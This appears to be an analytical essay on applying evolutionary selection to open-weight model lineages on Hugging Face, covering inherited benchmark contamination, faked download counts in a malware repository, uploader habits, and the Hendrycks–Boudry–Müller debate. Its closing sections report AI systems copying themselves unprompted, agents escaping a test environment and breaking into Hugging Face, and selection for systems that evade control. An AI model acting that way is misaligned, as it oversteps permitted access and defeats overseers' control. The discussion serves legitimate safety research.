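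Arena's October policy limits the leaderboard to "first-party foundation models", a condition absent from the April version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. This seems to exclude derivatives that hobbyists make from companies' models. If so, Arena can influence which base models people build on, but it no longer gives the makers of these derivatives a ranking to compete for.

### How an inflated score passes down a lineage

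Suppose model A answers 60 percent of new mathematics questions correctly. Its developer fine-tunes it on data that happen to include many questions from a public test, and it then scores 80 percent on that test. Model B has not seen the test and scores 66 percent on both the public questions and new ones. Someone merges the two models because both rank high. If the merge falls halfway between its parents, it scores 73 percent on the public test and 63 percent on new questions. The merge therefore ranks above B although it is worse at mathematics. The person who made the merge may never have seen a test question.

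Merging with a clean model has cut the inflation from 20 points to 10. Merging the result with a similar child of A would not reduce it further, because both parents have memorised the same answers. Related parents were common. For example, the parents of one merge in *Language Models are Super Mario* included NeuralBeagle14-7B and Turdus, which both descend from Beagle14-7B. There is no evidence that Beagle14-7B had memorised test answers, but if it had, both parents could have passed them on.

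Fourrier, Habib and colleagues (2024) write in *Open-LLM performances are plateauing, let's make it steep again*, a draft of Hugging Face's announcement, that models inherited contamination from their parents "several times" in the leaderboard's first year. The parents had been fine-tuned on data containing information from GSM8K or TruthfulQA, and their derivatives became contaminated by accident. Long chains of merges made the source hard to trace, partly because some parents had disappeared from the hub.

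A lineage can also get an inflated score without leaked answers. Suppose an uploader makes 50 merges of equal ability and publishes the one with the highest score. That merge probably got lucky on some questions. Its children may get the same questions right, because the questions never change and the answers depend on the weights. Fourrier and colleagues report that choosing parents by their test scores seemed to improve merges on those tests but not in real use, though they say this needs more research.

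Memorised answers and lucky matches with a fixed test can make an ability look more heritable than it is, because they can pass from parent to child along with everything else in the weights. The parent–offspring regression can then have a high slope for the test score even if the children inherit little of the ability that the test is supposed to measure. Random error in measuring parents instead lowers the slope, because the children do not share it.

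### Corrupted measurement or selection for scores

Gaming may corrupt the measurement of selection. A researcher who wants to know whether more capable models leave more descendants would naturally use test scores to measure capability. If contaminated models have high scores and many children, the researcher will wrongly conclude that they have many children because they are capable.

But the same events can also be described as selection for scores. If developers choose parents by their scores, and the children inherit those scores, then Lewontin's conditions hold for the score whatever it measures. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis similarly accused the leaderboard of tricking developers into making models that were "useless for real usage". In Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard*, a researcher who had helped with the leaderboard early on grants that this has some truth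 but objects to the suggestion that the ranking was worthless.

A small example shows how both interpretations can apply to the same data. Four parent models differ in ability (the percentage of new questions they answer correctly) and in inflation (the extra points they get on the public test). Developers see only the public score.

| Ability | Inflation | Public score | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
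| 50 | 0 | 50 | 2 |
| 50 | 10 | 60 | 6 |
| 60 | 0 | 60 | 6 |
| 60 | 10 | 70 | 10 |

If children inherit both properties exactly, the mean public score rises from 60 among the parents to 63.3 among the children. Mean ability rises from 55 to 56.7, and mean inflation from 5 to 6.7. Selection for scores increases ability, but only half of the gain in scores is a gain in ability. A researcher who treats the public score as ability will therefore estimate twice as much selection for ability as there was.

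How much of the gain in scores is inflation depends on how much the parents vary in inflation and in ability. If every parent's score were inflated by 10 points, selection could not change the inflation, and the whole gain would be in ability. If the parents were equally able and differed only in inflation, selection could raise scores only by raising inflation.

The example also assumes that a higher score brings more children. That is plausible, especially among people who made merges for the leaderboard, but the evidence is thin. Hugging Face found that the community made little use of many models on its leaderboard, including some at the top. The most used models were usually new base models from companies with a lot of computing power. Their high scores may have helped, but their makers' reputations helped too.

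The February 2025 rescoring could help test the assumption that a model's rank affects how many derivatives it gains, because it moved some models up or down the leaderboard without changing their weights, cards or uploaders. A researcher could compare how many derivatives these models gained before and after the correction. If rank matters, the models that moved up should have gained relative to those that moved down. The leaderboard closed only weeks later, so any effect had little time to appear. No one seems to have published this comparison.

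### Fresh test questions

Researchers can separate memorised answers from ability by testing each model on new versions of the same questions. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) does this for four public tests, using the original questions, paraphrases of them, and newly written questions of the same kind. A model that has memorised the original wording should do worse on the paraphrases than on the originals, while a model with real skill should do about equally well on both.

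Researchers checked the method on versions of Llama 2 that others had deliberately contaminated with test questions. When the questions were paraphrased, the scores of models trained on them fell 18.7 percentage points more than the original Llama 2's. Models trained only on the legitimate practice questions showed no such loss. The comparison with a clean model is necessary because paraphrasing can make a test harder for every model. On one test, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrased questions.

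Paraphrases failed to detect models that had trained on the paraphrased questions. The newly written questions did detect these models, which scored about 33 points higher on the paraphrases than on the new questions. A study of lineages should therefore use newly written questions as well as paraphrases, because nobody knows which form of the test an ancestor was trained on.

Xiao and Cheng then examined 47 public models and found that contamination hardly affected their order. The correlation between the rankings by original and paraphrased questions was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. By contrast, one of the deliberately contaminated models fell 17 places on GSM8K. The result for public models seems to conflict with the *ConStat* result, but the 47 came from established model families such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, whereas *ConStat* examined models that had come top out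 of thousands of submissions. Contamination may well be roughly equal among major releases and much more variable among derivatives made to climb a ranking, and selection can act on contamination only where it varies between models.

To find out whether derivatives inherit inflated scores, a researcher could start with the leaderboard's archived results. A user's copy of the results table on Hugging Face lists each model's score, its base model and its generation, from 0 to 10. Finding each model's immediate parent would require the hub's tags as well. The researcher could then test several hundred parent–child pairs on new questions and calculate each model's inflation:

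inflation = (public score − score on new questions) − (the same difference for a clean model).

Regressing the children's score inflation on their parents' would measure how strongly models inherit it. A second regression, using scores on new questions, would measure the same for ability. The parent-child pairs should come from across the ranking, because models near the top are likely to have been lucky on the public questions and will tend to do worse on any new set.

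An experiment would rule out shared contaminated training data as the reason both parent and child have inflated scores. A researcher could train 20 of 40 copies of a base model on test questions, then fine-tune all 40 on identical clean data and repeat the clean fine-tuning for several generations. Any extra inflation in the descendants of the contaminated copies must then be inherited. Merging some of the copies in known proportions would also show whether inflation falls by half when one parent is clean.

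To measure selection, the researcher would also need each model's number of children, and could then estimate separately how strongly that number depends on ability and on inflation. If ability predicts the number of children when inflation is held constant, developers are probably finding good models by means other than the public score, or at least despite its errors. If ability and inflation predict it equally well, as in the table, developers are probably relying on the score alone.

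### Faked downloads and likes

Developers who build on a contaminated model produce real derivatives, even if a misleading score attracted them, but faked counts record use or approval that never happened. On 7 May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in a repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which posed as a model released by OpenAI and copied its model card almost word for word. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository reached first place on the hub's trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Hugging Face then removed it.

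HiddenLayer examined the names of the 667 accounts that had liked it. Of these, 504 consisted of a first name, a last name and three digits, and 153 of an adjective, a noun and four digits. Only ten fit neither pattern. Some of the accounts also followed another user whose six repositories contained nearly identical malicious code. Several of those repositories had names typical of quantizations or merges, such as Qwopus-GLM-18B-Merged-GGUF.

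HiddenLayer concluded that the counts were almost certainly inflated. The downloads came at nearly four per second, which would not have been hard to fake because one program can send many requests per second. Some may still have come from real people who saw the repository at the top of the list.

One such repository can distort a comparison of traits. Suppose 1,000 models with some trait and 1,000 without it both average 100 downloads. If the fake has the trait, its 244,000 downloads raise the first group's average to about 344, and the trait appears to more than triple downloads. The error may also be systematic, because a fake that copies a successful model's card copies its recorded traits, such as its languages and the length of its documentation.

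Two of the usual cleaning rules, a minimum number of downloads and an age limit, would not remove this repository, because it had far more than 200 downloads and was less than a year old. Counting at most one download per user per day would remove most of the fake downloads if they came from a few computers, but it would work less well if they came from thousands of internet addresses.

Leaving out models that have since been deleted from the hub would remove the repository. But it would also remove models whose owners deleted them for ordinary reasons, and a researcher with a copy of the records from 7 May would not know that the repository was about to be deleted. Checking for the pattern in the account names would catch 657 of the 667 likes, but it would also exclude some real people who add digits to their names, and it would fail as soon as someone generated less regular names.

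Smaller frauds are harder to detect. Most of the models in Wu and colleagues' data had fewer than two likes, so two fake accounts could lift a model above them without a visible burst of likes. Derivative counts are only slightly more laborious to fake, since an uploader can publish dozens of trivial copies and name the same parent for each. Lambert and Brand's rule of ignoring derivatives with five or fewer downloads would remove these copies unless the uploader faked their downloads too.

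Removing fake likes does not remove any real attention they attracted. If 50 fake likes put a legitimate model on the trending list and ten developers then fine-tune it, those ten derivatives are real and belong in the count of its children. A researcher who has removed the likes will see a model that did unusually well for no apparent reason and may credit its licence or size. To avoid this, the researcher should record which models had suspicious likes and check whether the result changes when those models are left out.

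## Why people upload derivatives and how this shapes the trees

A model cannot copy itself, so a person or a script has to publish every derivative on a hub. The reason may have little to do with the parent's traits. A student may publish a model to pass a course, and a script may publish ten copies of every model released that day. If a researcher treats each derivative as a separate choice in favour of its parent, the results will partly reflect the uploaders' habits.

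### Who uploads derivatives

Direct evidence about uploaders' motives is scarce, so researchers mostly infer them from what people publish. Wu and colleagues sorted about 60,000 models by the type of account that published them. Two thirds came from accounts with no organisation badge, which include most individuals. Companies published 16 percent, online communities 9 percent, and universities and non-profits about 4 percent each. Companies have a larger share of downloads than of models. In the sample of leading models in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, they received 37 percent of downloads in 2025, down from 69 percent in the years up to 2022, while individual users' share rose from 17 to 39 percent.

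Companies publish models to attract users and developers, some of whom may later pay for other services. According to the spring review by Hugging Face (2026), most major developers now release each model in a range of sizes. Interest in a model usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, so companies have a reason to release new versions often. Many also publish fine-tunes and quantizations of their own models. For example, the hub lists Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a child of Qwen2.5-7B, but Alibaba made both, so this link is not evidence that the parent attracted anyone else.

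Repackagers make other people's models easier to run. Some also develop the software that runs them, and ready-made files make that software more useful. Others may mainly gain followers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that three repackaging organisations together received over 22 percent of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025.

Several repackagers often convert the same model. *EvoCache* (Wang and Buyya, 2026) examined the 1,000 most downloaded GGUF repositories as of 22 August 2026. Of the 100 most downloaded language models in this format, 61 were available from at least two publishers, with a median of three. Much of the competition among repackagers is therefore over the same popular parents.

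Researchers publish models so that others can check and extend their results. A study that compares dozens of fine-tunes of one parent can add many siblings at once. Hobbyists may want a model for their own use, enjoy the work or hope for recognition, and a few get paid. In the census of models with their safety training removed, 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned a model from a well-known independent developer. Repackagers then made 73 copies of it.

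Students publish models as coursework. Hugging Face's *Submit your final project!*, a page from a course on fine-tuning, tells students to train a model, upload it to the hub and submit its results to a leaderboard. Students in an older course on reinforcement learning also upload their models, and must pass 80 percent of the assignments to get a certificate, according to Simonini's *Get your Deep Reinforcement Learning Certificate*. One graduate can therefore leave several models on the hub that were not meant for anyone else to use.

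Some training software publishes models by default. LeRobot, Hugging Face's software for training robots, uploads the finished model unless the user adds a setting to prevent it, according to Hugging Face's *Imitation Learning on Real-World Robots*. The tutorial also shows how to upload copies saved during training as separate models. For users without a suitable computer, LeRobot can train the model on Hugging Face's machines and upload the result, as Hugging Face's *Cheat sheet* explains. By contrast, *RL Swarm*, a program for training models across many people's computers, uploads a participant's model only if the participant enters an access code for the hub.

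When a tool uploads models by default, a person decides to train a model but may never think about whether to publish it. If two programs are equally popular but only one uploads automatically, the parents that one's users choose will appear to have more children, because more of those users' work becomes visible.

### Producers and repackagers in the census

10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had produced original models and at least 1,011 that had repackaged them. Only 24 percent of the producers also repackaged models. The repackagers took models from the producers' public pages and showed no sign of coordinating with them. Some repackagers worked from requests, and one had a public request system with about 3,000 discussions.

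About 61 percent of producers had only one model in the census, and together they made roughly a fifth of the originals. Another 22 accounts made 31 percent of the originals. Repackaging was even more concentrated, with three accounts making over half of the copies.

The census covers one kind of model, whose producers may have unusual motives, so the division of labour could be different for speech recognisers or medical models. But the finding that a few accounts do most of the repackaging agrees with the download data for the whole hub.

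### How uploaders' habits bias the estimates

A script that converts every new model makes reproductive success look more uniform than it is. Suppose half of all models have a permissive licence and average three fine-tunes each, while the rest average one. Permissive models then have 75 percent of the children. If a script adds ten quantizations to every model, the averages become 13 and 11, and permissive models' share falls to 54 percent, even though developers' preferences have not changed. In the Price equation, the covariance between licence and number of children stays the same, but the mean number of children rises from 2 to 12, so the selection term falls to a sixth of its size.

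A request queue has a different effect, because repackagers convert the models people ask for. The number of copies then follows demand among people who know about both the model and the queue. The count is useful evidence of demand, but it overlaps with downloads and likes. If a model reaches the trending list and 20 people request a conversion, its downloads, likes and derivatives will all rise, and a researcher might wrongly treat these as three independent signs that the model is good.

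Repackagers can also select for a label. One of the most active accounts in the census chose models whose names or descriptions contained particular keywords. Two models with identical weights could have different numbers of copies because only one had the right word in its name. A researcher who tested neither model would probably conclude that the behaviour described by the keyword had attracted the repackager.

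Accounts that publish many models can make developers' habits look inherited. Suppose one developer always uses the MIT licence and another always uses Apache 2.0. Each publishes a chain of 100 models, naming the previous model as the parent of the next. All 198 links join models with the same licence, so the parent–offspring regression has a slope of 1. But each developer might have chosen that licence whatever model they started from. A researcher could check by recalculating the slope using only links between models from different accounts. If it falls from 1 to 0.2, most of the apparent inheritance was due to developers' habits.

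This check discards real inheritance along with the effects of developers' habits. A developer who makes ten successive fine-tunes of one model does pass on most of its weights each time. For a trait such as the refusal rate, retraining some of the parents on randomly assigned data would better separate inheritance from habit.

Coursework and default uploads mainly distort the shape of the trees. If a teacher recommends a small model and 1,000 students fine-tune it, the model gains 1,000 children from what was largely one decision. Few of those children are likely to have derivatives, so the tree becomes broader but not deeper. Saved copies from one training run can instead make a tree deeper. LeRobot can train new robot models instead of fine-tuning existing ones. New models have no parent to name, so a popular tutorial can add thousands of tiny families to the hub.

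The type of uploader affects popularity too. Wu and colleagues trained their program on models from one type of account to predict which were popular, measured by downloads, and tested it on models from another type. It ranked a popular model above an unpopular one about 85 percent of the time within the same type, but 68 percent of the time across types. Moving between tasks, such as from language to images, reduced this figure slightly less, from 84 to 70 percent. The researchers suggest that release practices differ more between types of uploader than between tasks. A trait that predicts success among companies' models may therefore predict it poorly among hobbyists' models.

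### A trait that seems to triple reproduction

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether permissive licences increase reproductive success. The data contain 100 models with permissive licences and 100 with restrictive ones. Every model has five fine-tunes, and 1,000 different developers published one fine-tune each. One repackager also converts every permissively licensed model to ten levels of precision and publishes each version separately, but avoids models with restrictive licences for fear of legal trouble.

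| What the researcher counts | Per permissive model | Per restrictive model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All derivatives | 15 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Distinct uploaders | 6 | 5 | 1.2 |
| Derivatives without the repackager | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |

Permissive licences seem to triple reproductive success, but one account is responsible for the whole apparent effect. Of the 2,000 derivatives, 1,500 are based on permissive models, which is far too many to be due to chance if the researcher treats each derivative as an independent choice. Grouping the derivatives by uploader reveals that the other 1,000 developers split evenly between the two kinds of licence.

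Permissive models did leave three times as many derivatives, and the Price equation correctly counts this as selection. But this does not show that developers in general prefer permissive licences, or that the advantage would continue if the repackager stopped work. The advantage would also have little effect on later generations, because quantizations seldom have descendants.

### Correcting for uploaders

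Grouping derivatives by uploader is easy because each model's identifier begins with the account name. Researchers could reanalyse Laufer and colleagues' published dataset of 1.86 million models this way. There are three main methods, and each loses some information.

#### Uploader effects

A statistical model can include an effect for each uploader. Let *n*ᵤᵢ be the number of derivatives that uploader *u* makes from model *i*, and let *z*ᵢ be 1 if the model has a permissive licence and 0 if not. One suitable formula is

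log E(*n*ᵤᵢ) = *a*ᵤ + (*b* + *b*ᵤ)*z*ᵢ.

Here *a*ᵤ describes how much the uploader publishes, *b* is the typical preference for permissive licences, and *b*ᵤ is how far this uploader's preference differs from the typical one. The *b*ᵤ term is essential because a formula with only *a*ᵤ and *b* would account for the repackager's large output but not its unusual preference, and would still give a threefold advantage in the example. With *b*ᵤ included, the typical preference is close to zero and the repackager appears as an exception.

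The analysis also needs an effect for the account that published the parent, because a famous company's models attract developers whatever their licence. The strictest approach compares only models from the same account. If a company's permissive models have more derivatives than its restrictive ones, the company's fame cannot explain the difference. But accounts that have only one model or always use the same licence provide no such comparison, so this approach would exclude 61 percent of producers in the census.

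A hierarchical model can keep these accounts by treating their average success as random variation around a common mean. The usual form assumes that this variation is unrelated to the trait, which is doubtful if famous companies tend to choose permissive licences. Any correction for the parent's account can also remove part of the trait's effect, for example if a company became well known because its licences were permissive.

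#### Counting distinct uploaders

Counting the different accounts that build on each model is simpler and needs no assumptions about how preferences vary. It stops one account from dominating the result and makes fake derivatives less useful unless the faker also creates many accounts.

However, counting distinct uploaders gives 50 careful fine-tunes by one developer the same weight as one careless upload by another. It also counts each account as one person, but a person can have several accounts, and one of the repackaging accounts in the census belongs to a community of about 4,000 members. The Price equation doesn't apply to these counts, because it requires the actual number of children to predict the next generation's average. The number of distinct uploaders is therefore a better measure of how widely developers choose a model than of its reproductive success.

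Matching file fingerprints misses almost all duplicate conversions of a model. Wang and Buyya found 738 cases in which different publishers had converted the same model at the same nominal precision, and in 724 of them the publishers shared no identical file. The files differ because publishers use different sample texts to decide which weights need the most careful rounding, and because they arrange their files differently. In a comparison of 23 pairs with different settings, the typical pair still had the same value in 81 percent of the bytes that could be compared. A researcher looking for duplicates should therefore match models by parent, format and precision.

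#### Leaving out automated accounts

A researcher can exclude accounts that publish hundreds of models a month, reuse one model card for every model, or produce only quantizations. Excluding these accounts gives the right answer in the licence example and prevents a script that treats every model alike from hiding real differences in reproduction.

But some automated uploads still reflect people's choices. A script that works from a request queue uploads what people asked for, so excluding its output removes evidence of what they wanted. It also excludes much of how models reach users, given the repackagers' share of downloads. That would be a serious loss for a study of which traits people encounter.

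The method also misses automation spread across many ordinary accounts. If 5,000 people each upload one robot model because their software does so by default, no account looks unusual. Excluding models whose cards contain the software's standard text would remove many of these uploads, but also fine-tunes by people who chose the parent model carefully and did not edit the card. The method can also miss models that an AI agent uploads from its owner's account.

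To predict the makeup of the next generation, a researcher should keep every derivative and allow for differences between uploaders in the margin of error. Estimating uploader effects or counting distinct accounts makes more sense for finding out what developers prefer. A large difference between the results would mean that a few accounts were responsible for much of the selection.

### Storage, removal and licences

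The hub's rules affect which derivatives people publish and how long they keep them. According to Hugging Face's *Storage limits*, free accounts get 100 gigabytes of private storage and a variable amount of public storage. Two full copies of a model the size of Qwen3.8-27B, at 56 gigabytes each, would exceed the private limit, so someone who wants to store a second fine-tune has a reason to make it public, even if nobody else is likely to use it. Hugging Face discourages this by asking people to upload only what is useful to others.

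Public storage has limits too. An apparently older version of the rules, in Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, gave free accounts "usually up to 5TB for impactful work", but the newer page gives no figure for them. An individual's paid plan includes up to 10 terabytes, enough for about 178 full copies of Qwen3.8-27B or 714 four-bit copies. Extra space costs 12 dollars per terabyte per month, or about 67 cents for each full copy and 17 cents for each four-bit copy. An adapter with one percent as many weights would cost less than a cent. These prices favour small derivatives regardless of how well they work.

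The rules explicitly count "hundreds of automated quants" towards an account's limit. A repackager who runs short of space may stop converting every new model and focus on popular ones. The number of copies would then start to follow demand, and a researcher could mistake this for a change in users' preferences. Hugging Face sometimes grants extra storage to people who can show likes, downloads or citations, so uploaders with popular models can keep more models online, including their unpopular ones.

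Some uploaders delete models to save space or in protest. One took 448 models (7.5 terabytes) offline because of storage limits. Uploaders can also reduce a repository's history to a single version, which permanently erases its earlier files. Researchers then can't find out how a model card read on the day of release.

Deletions can remove a large part of a trait's apparent success at once. The repackager in the census who selected models by keyword has since disappeared from the hub, along with 936 copies. Without them, the average falls from about 2.4 copies per original to 2.1. The loss is uneven because it affects only models with the repackager's keywords in their names or descriptions. Researchers who need a fair count should save the records regularly, because a later snapshot will omit deleted copies.

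Changes to the hub can alter the trees even when people train models as before. In March 2026, the hub introduced storage buckets, which hold files without presenting them as a model. Hugging Face (2026) lists storing saved copies from training as one use for the buckets. If developers move these copies into buckets, some long lineages will stop growing. Someone comparing 2025 with 2026 could then wrongly conclude that people had become less willing to build on their own work.

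A model's licence can affect how many developers publish their derivatives, even if it doesn't affect how many build on the model. Suppose 100 developers fine-tune a model with a permissive licence and 100 fine-tune one whose licence forbids them to distribute the result. If 40 of the first group publish their models but only 10 of the second group do, the permissive model will appear four times as successful, although developers built on both equally often. Some models also require users to accept conditions or share information to get access. These models accounted for 3.6 percent of downloads in 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Someone who avoids the conditions by downloading a re-upload may then name the copy as the parent, so the derivative isn't recorded as a child of the original model.

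## Natural selection, breeding or a new description

People, or programs that people set up, make and publish nearly every derivative on a hub. Some authors nevertheless expect natural selection to give AI systems traits people do not want. Others compare the process to dog and crop breeding, which people control. A sceptic could reply that both comparisons only rename the choices of users and companies. Hub records can help decide between these views where their predictions differ.

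### The argument for unwanted traits

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023), of the Center for AI Safety, argues in five steps that the most influential AI systems of the future will probably be selfish.

1. Many AI systems will exist, with different goals, abilities and constraints.
2. New systems will resemble earlier ones, because developers modify existing models, imitate successful ones and reuse data and designs.
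3. Some systems will spread more than others, partly because of their traits.
4. Some of the traits that help a system to spread will harm people.
5. Competition will keep companies and governments from removing those traits.

The first three steps are Lewontin's conditions, and the danger comes from the last two. To illustrate the fourth step, Hendrycks imagines one AI system that is easy to switch off and another so built into daily operations that switching it off would be disruptive. Operators will switch off the first more often, so the second is more likely to persist. For the fifth, one company might tell its AI never to break the law while another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options and will sometimes earn more, which puts pressure on the first company to loosen its rules.

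Hendrycks uses "selfish" for behaviour that increases the spread of a system's own information, often at others' expense and with or without intent. An AI that automates a task and leaves people jobless counts as selfish in this sense. A commenter on the forum page *AI and evolution* objects that evolutionary selfishness and selfish motives can each occur without the other. Parents usually care for a child out of concern for the child, but their care also spreads their genes. Similarly, a chatbot might displace its rivals because people value its honesty, so evidence that a trait spreads is not by itself evidence that it harms anyone.

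An appendix to Hendrycks's paper gives stricter conditions, taken from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. The trait must help cause its carriers to leave more copies, and the variation must persist without developmental bias, which resembles transmission bias. Licences on the hub do not clearly meet either condition, because nobody has shown that a permissive licence brings a model more derivatives, and uploaders tend to relabel models in one direction. The conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, so selection could still act on licences, but a researcher would have to measure it.

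In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a related argument, *Evolvable AI*, in the journal PNAS. Their abstract distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and control weakens. They expect selfish replication in an ecosystem to produce cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple systems. One of their examples is Tierra, a virtual environment in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there although nobody had selected for them.

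The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* argues that breeding is not safe either. Animal breeders have mostly selected for traits that leave their control over reproduction intact, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may help a system escape control. Imperfect control adds a further problem because the variants that remain are those best able to evade it, as happens when bacteria become resistant to antibiotics.

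### Domestication with many breeders

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. They object that these conditions cover both breeding and blind selection, and that only blind selection can be expected to produce selfishness. They accuse Hendrycks of showing that AI development is "natural selection" in the broad sense, then drawing a conclusion that requires the narrow one. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and leave different numbers of offspring, but people have bred many of them to be meek and obedient, and have killed dogs that attacked people or kept them from breeding.

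Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. A domesticated AI is not necessarily safe. An army could select weapons for their deadliness, just as some people have bred dogs to fight. But the traits that spread would still be the ones the breeders wanted.

Hendrycks anticipates this reply. The appendix treats most commercial AI development as natural selection because people who choose under competition often choose what keeps them competitive rather than what they would ideally want. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition can also favour safety. Airlines became safer while competing for passengers, and the costs that followed the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. They add that this depends on regulation, liability and customers who demand safety. Passengers also have an unusually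 direct interest in safety because they are on the plane. Someone who downloads a model to write spam does not bear the harm it causes, so their choice creates no similar pressure for safety.

The comparison with breeding is hard to apply to open-weight models. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes an April paper by Müller and colleagues, which answers that the process looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology" because these models are cheap to copy and change, and many users, hobbyists and competitors affect which versions succeed. Selection also acts at several stages. A company may select for docility before platforms select for engagement and attackers select for offensive ability.

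Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people produced the medieval varieties of crops and dogs without a central plan. Because they wanted different things, they bred many kinds of dog. Boudry expects that a variety of users will similarly make AI less likely to converge on one selfish type. An attacker who picks a model for its skill at hacking is a breeder with bad intentions, and the resulting harm comes from those intentions rather than from blind evolution.

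The history of breeding is less reassuring than this suggests, because people can control every act of reproduction and still produce traits that none of them planned. Darwin separated "methodical selection", in which people deliberately breed for a trait, from "unconscious selection", in which traits accumulate without anyone intending it. *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection” and their significance* explains that Darwin thought unconscious selection had played a fundamental part in domestication. Boudry grants that many of the medieval breeders' decisions were unconscious.

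A hub fits this description quite well. People control most of the copying, but they often know little about the traits they are spreading. For example, developers built on models that had memorised test answers, one repackager chose models by keywords in their names, and some scripts convert every new model. Human control over copying may also be weakening, because AI agents now create many new repositories. An agent is still under human control in Boudry and Friederich's sense if it uploads a model on its user's instructions, but not if it decides for itself what to copy.

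Models with their safety training removed show why it matters whose wishes a trait goes against. They spread against the wishes of the companies that trained the originals, but the people who make and download them want models that refuse less. Refusing less also makes a model more obedient to its user. The spread of these models shows that the original developers have lost control, which supports Müller and colleagues' description of open-weight copying, but it is not evidence that the models behave selfishly.

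#### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry condensed the essay into a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*, which the journal published together with a reply in July 2026. Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even breeding can go wrong because people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, which may not reveal rare catastrophic failures. If a model fails badly in one in 10,000 situations, a test of 1,000 situations has only about a 10 percent chance of revealing it.

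Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that until recently all breeders worked this way, selecting animals by appearance and behaviour without understanding genes. This is true, but it does not make the method safe. Boudry and Friederich mention that potato varieties have turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. The hidden preference for owls in Vo and colleagues' experiment shows that something similar is possible in language models.

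The reply also cites studies in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or broke into other computers to do so. A reader of Boudry's second essay adds a recent case in which OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. These cases show that some systems can act or copy themselves without permission, but for selection to follow, the copies would also have to differ, pass on their differences and keep reproducing over many generations. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the self-copying is not yet a result of evolution, though they say it makes a transition to uncontrolled evolution possible.

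### Whether selection only renames people's choices

Saying that selection favours small models may mean only that people often build on them. If every statement about selection can be restated this way, evolutionary terms add nothing to an ordinary account of what users and companies want.

Fitting the Price equation to hub data does not answer the objection, because the equation holds for any population whose members a researcher can link to earlier ones. It would also hold for a restaurant chain that based each year's menu on the last. *Spread of the cycles*, an article on how human systems come to dominate the world, likewise treats populations under natural selection as only some of those the equation describes.

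The dispute about breeding is also partly about words. *The causes of COVID-19* quotes the philosopher Robert Brandon's view that artificial selection is "just one type of natural selection". Boudry and Friederich agree that this classification makes no substantive difference. It does matter whether an account can forecast which traits will spread and how far.

An evolutionary account can include consequences that a list of developers' preferences would miss. Suppose half of all new fine-tunes start from Mistral 7B and half from Qwen 2.5, and all keep their parent's tokenizer. Mistral then gains a reputation for mathematics and becomes the parent of 80 percent. Its tokenizer, which needs 8.3 times as many tokens for Amharic as for English, also goes from 50 to 80 percent of new fine-tunes, although nobody chose a model for its Amharic. Biologists call it hitchhiking when a trait spreads along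 with another that was selected. Explaining the tokenizer's spread requires both the developers' preference for Mistral and inheritance.

Through hitchhiking, selection could, in a modest sense, shape AI in ways people do not choose. This happens under breeding as well as blind selection. It doesn't particularly favour selfish traits, since a harmless trait can spread with the chosen one as easily as a harmful one.

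### Forecasts for later generations

Take again the four models that refuse 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of test requests, with the regression line child = 4 + 0.7 × parent. Their mean is 50. Suppose they now leave four, three, two and one children respectively. Counting each parent once for every child gives an offspring-weighted mean of

(4 × 20 + 3 × 40 + 2 × 60 + 1 × 80) / 10 = 40.

The next generation should therefore average 4 + 0.7 × 40 = 32 percent. If all the parents had left equal numbers of children, it would have averaged 4 + 0.7 × 50 = 39. Of the total fall of 18 points, 11 come from transmission bias and 7 from selection. In general, selection changes the next generation's mean by

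*R* = *bS*,

where *b* is the slope and *S* is the offspring-weighted mean minus the parents' mean, here −10. Biologists call this the breeder's equation and use it to predict the results of breeding programmes.

A researcher who fits the line to these ten children and then calculates their mean will get 32 by arithmetic alone, whatever caused the differences. The researcher can test the rules only by applying them to a generation that wasn't used to fit them.

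In the example, each model has 5 − refusal rate/20 children. If this rule still holds for the ten children, whose mean refusal rate is 32 percent, their offspring-weighted mean is about 29.1 percent. Their own children should then average 4 + 0.7 × 29.1, or about 24.4 percent. The table compares this forecast with two simpler ones.

| Forecast of the mean refusal rate | Parents | Children | Grandchildren |
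|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Transmission bias only | 50 | 39 | 31.3 |
| Transmission bias and selection | 50 | 32 | 24.4 |

The refusal rate falls in both of the lower rows, so a fall does not prove selection. With this line, transmission bias alone would eventually lower the rate to about 13 percent. The forecasts differ in how fast the rate falls.

Selection among the children lowers the grandchildren's mean by only 2 points, compared with 7 a generation earlier, mainly because the children differ less than the parents did. This calculation gives all the children of one parent the same refusal rate, but real siblings differ, which would leave more variation for selection to act on. A forecast therefore needs the spread of the trait among the children as well as its mean.

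If Hendrycks or Müller and colleagues are right that selection acts strongly and persistently on open models, the forecast in the last row should be closest to the outcome. Boudry and Friederich could accept that result, since breeding also produces it, but they would expect the forecast to fail when the breeders' aims change. A sceptic about evolutionary language would expect a forecast based on demand, using surveys of developers or hardware prices, to be at least as accurate without any data on inheritance.

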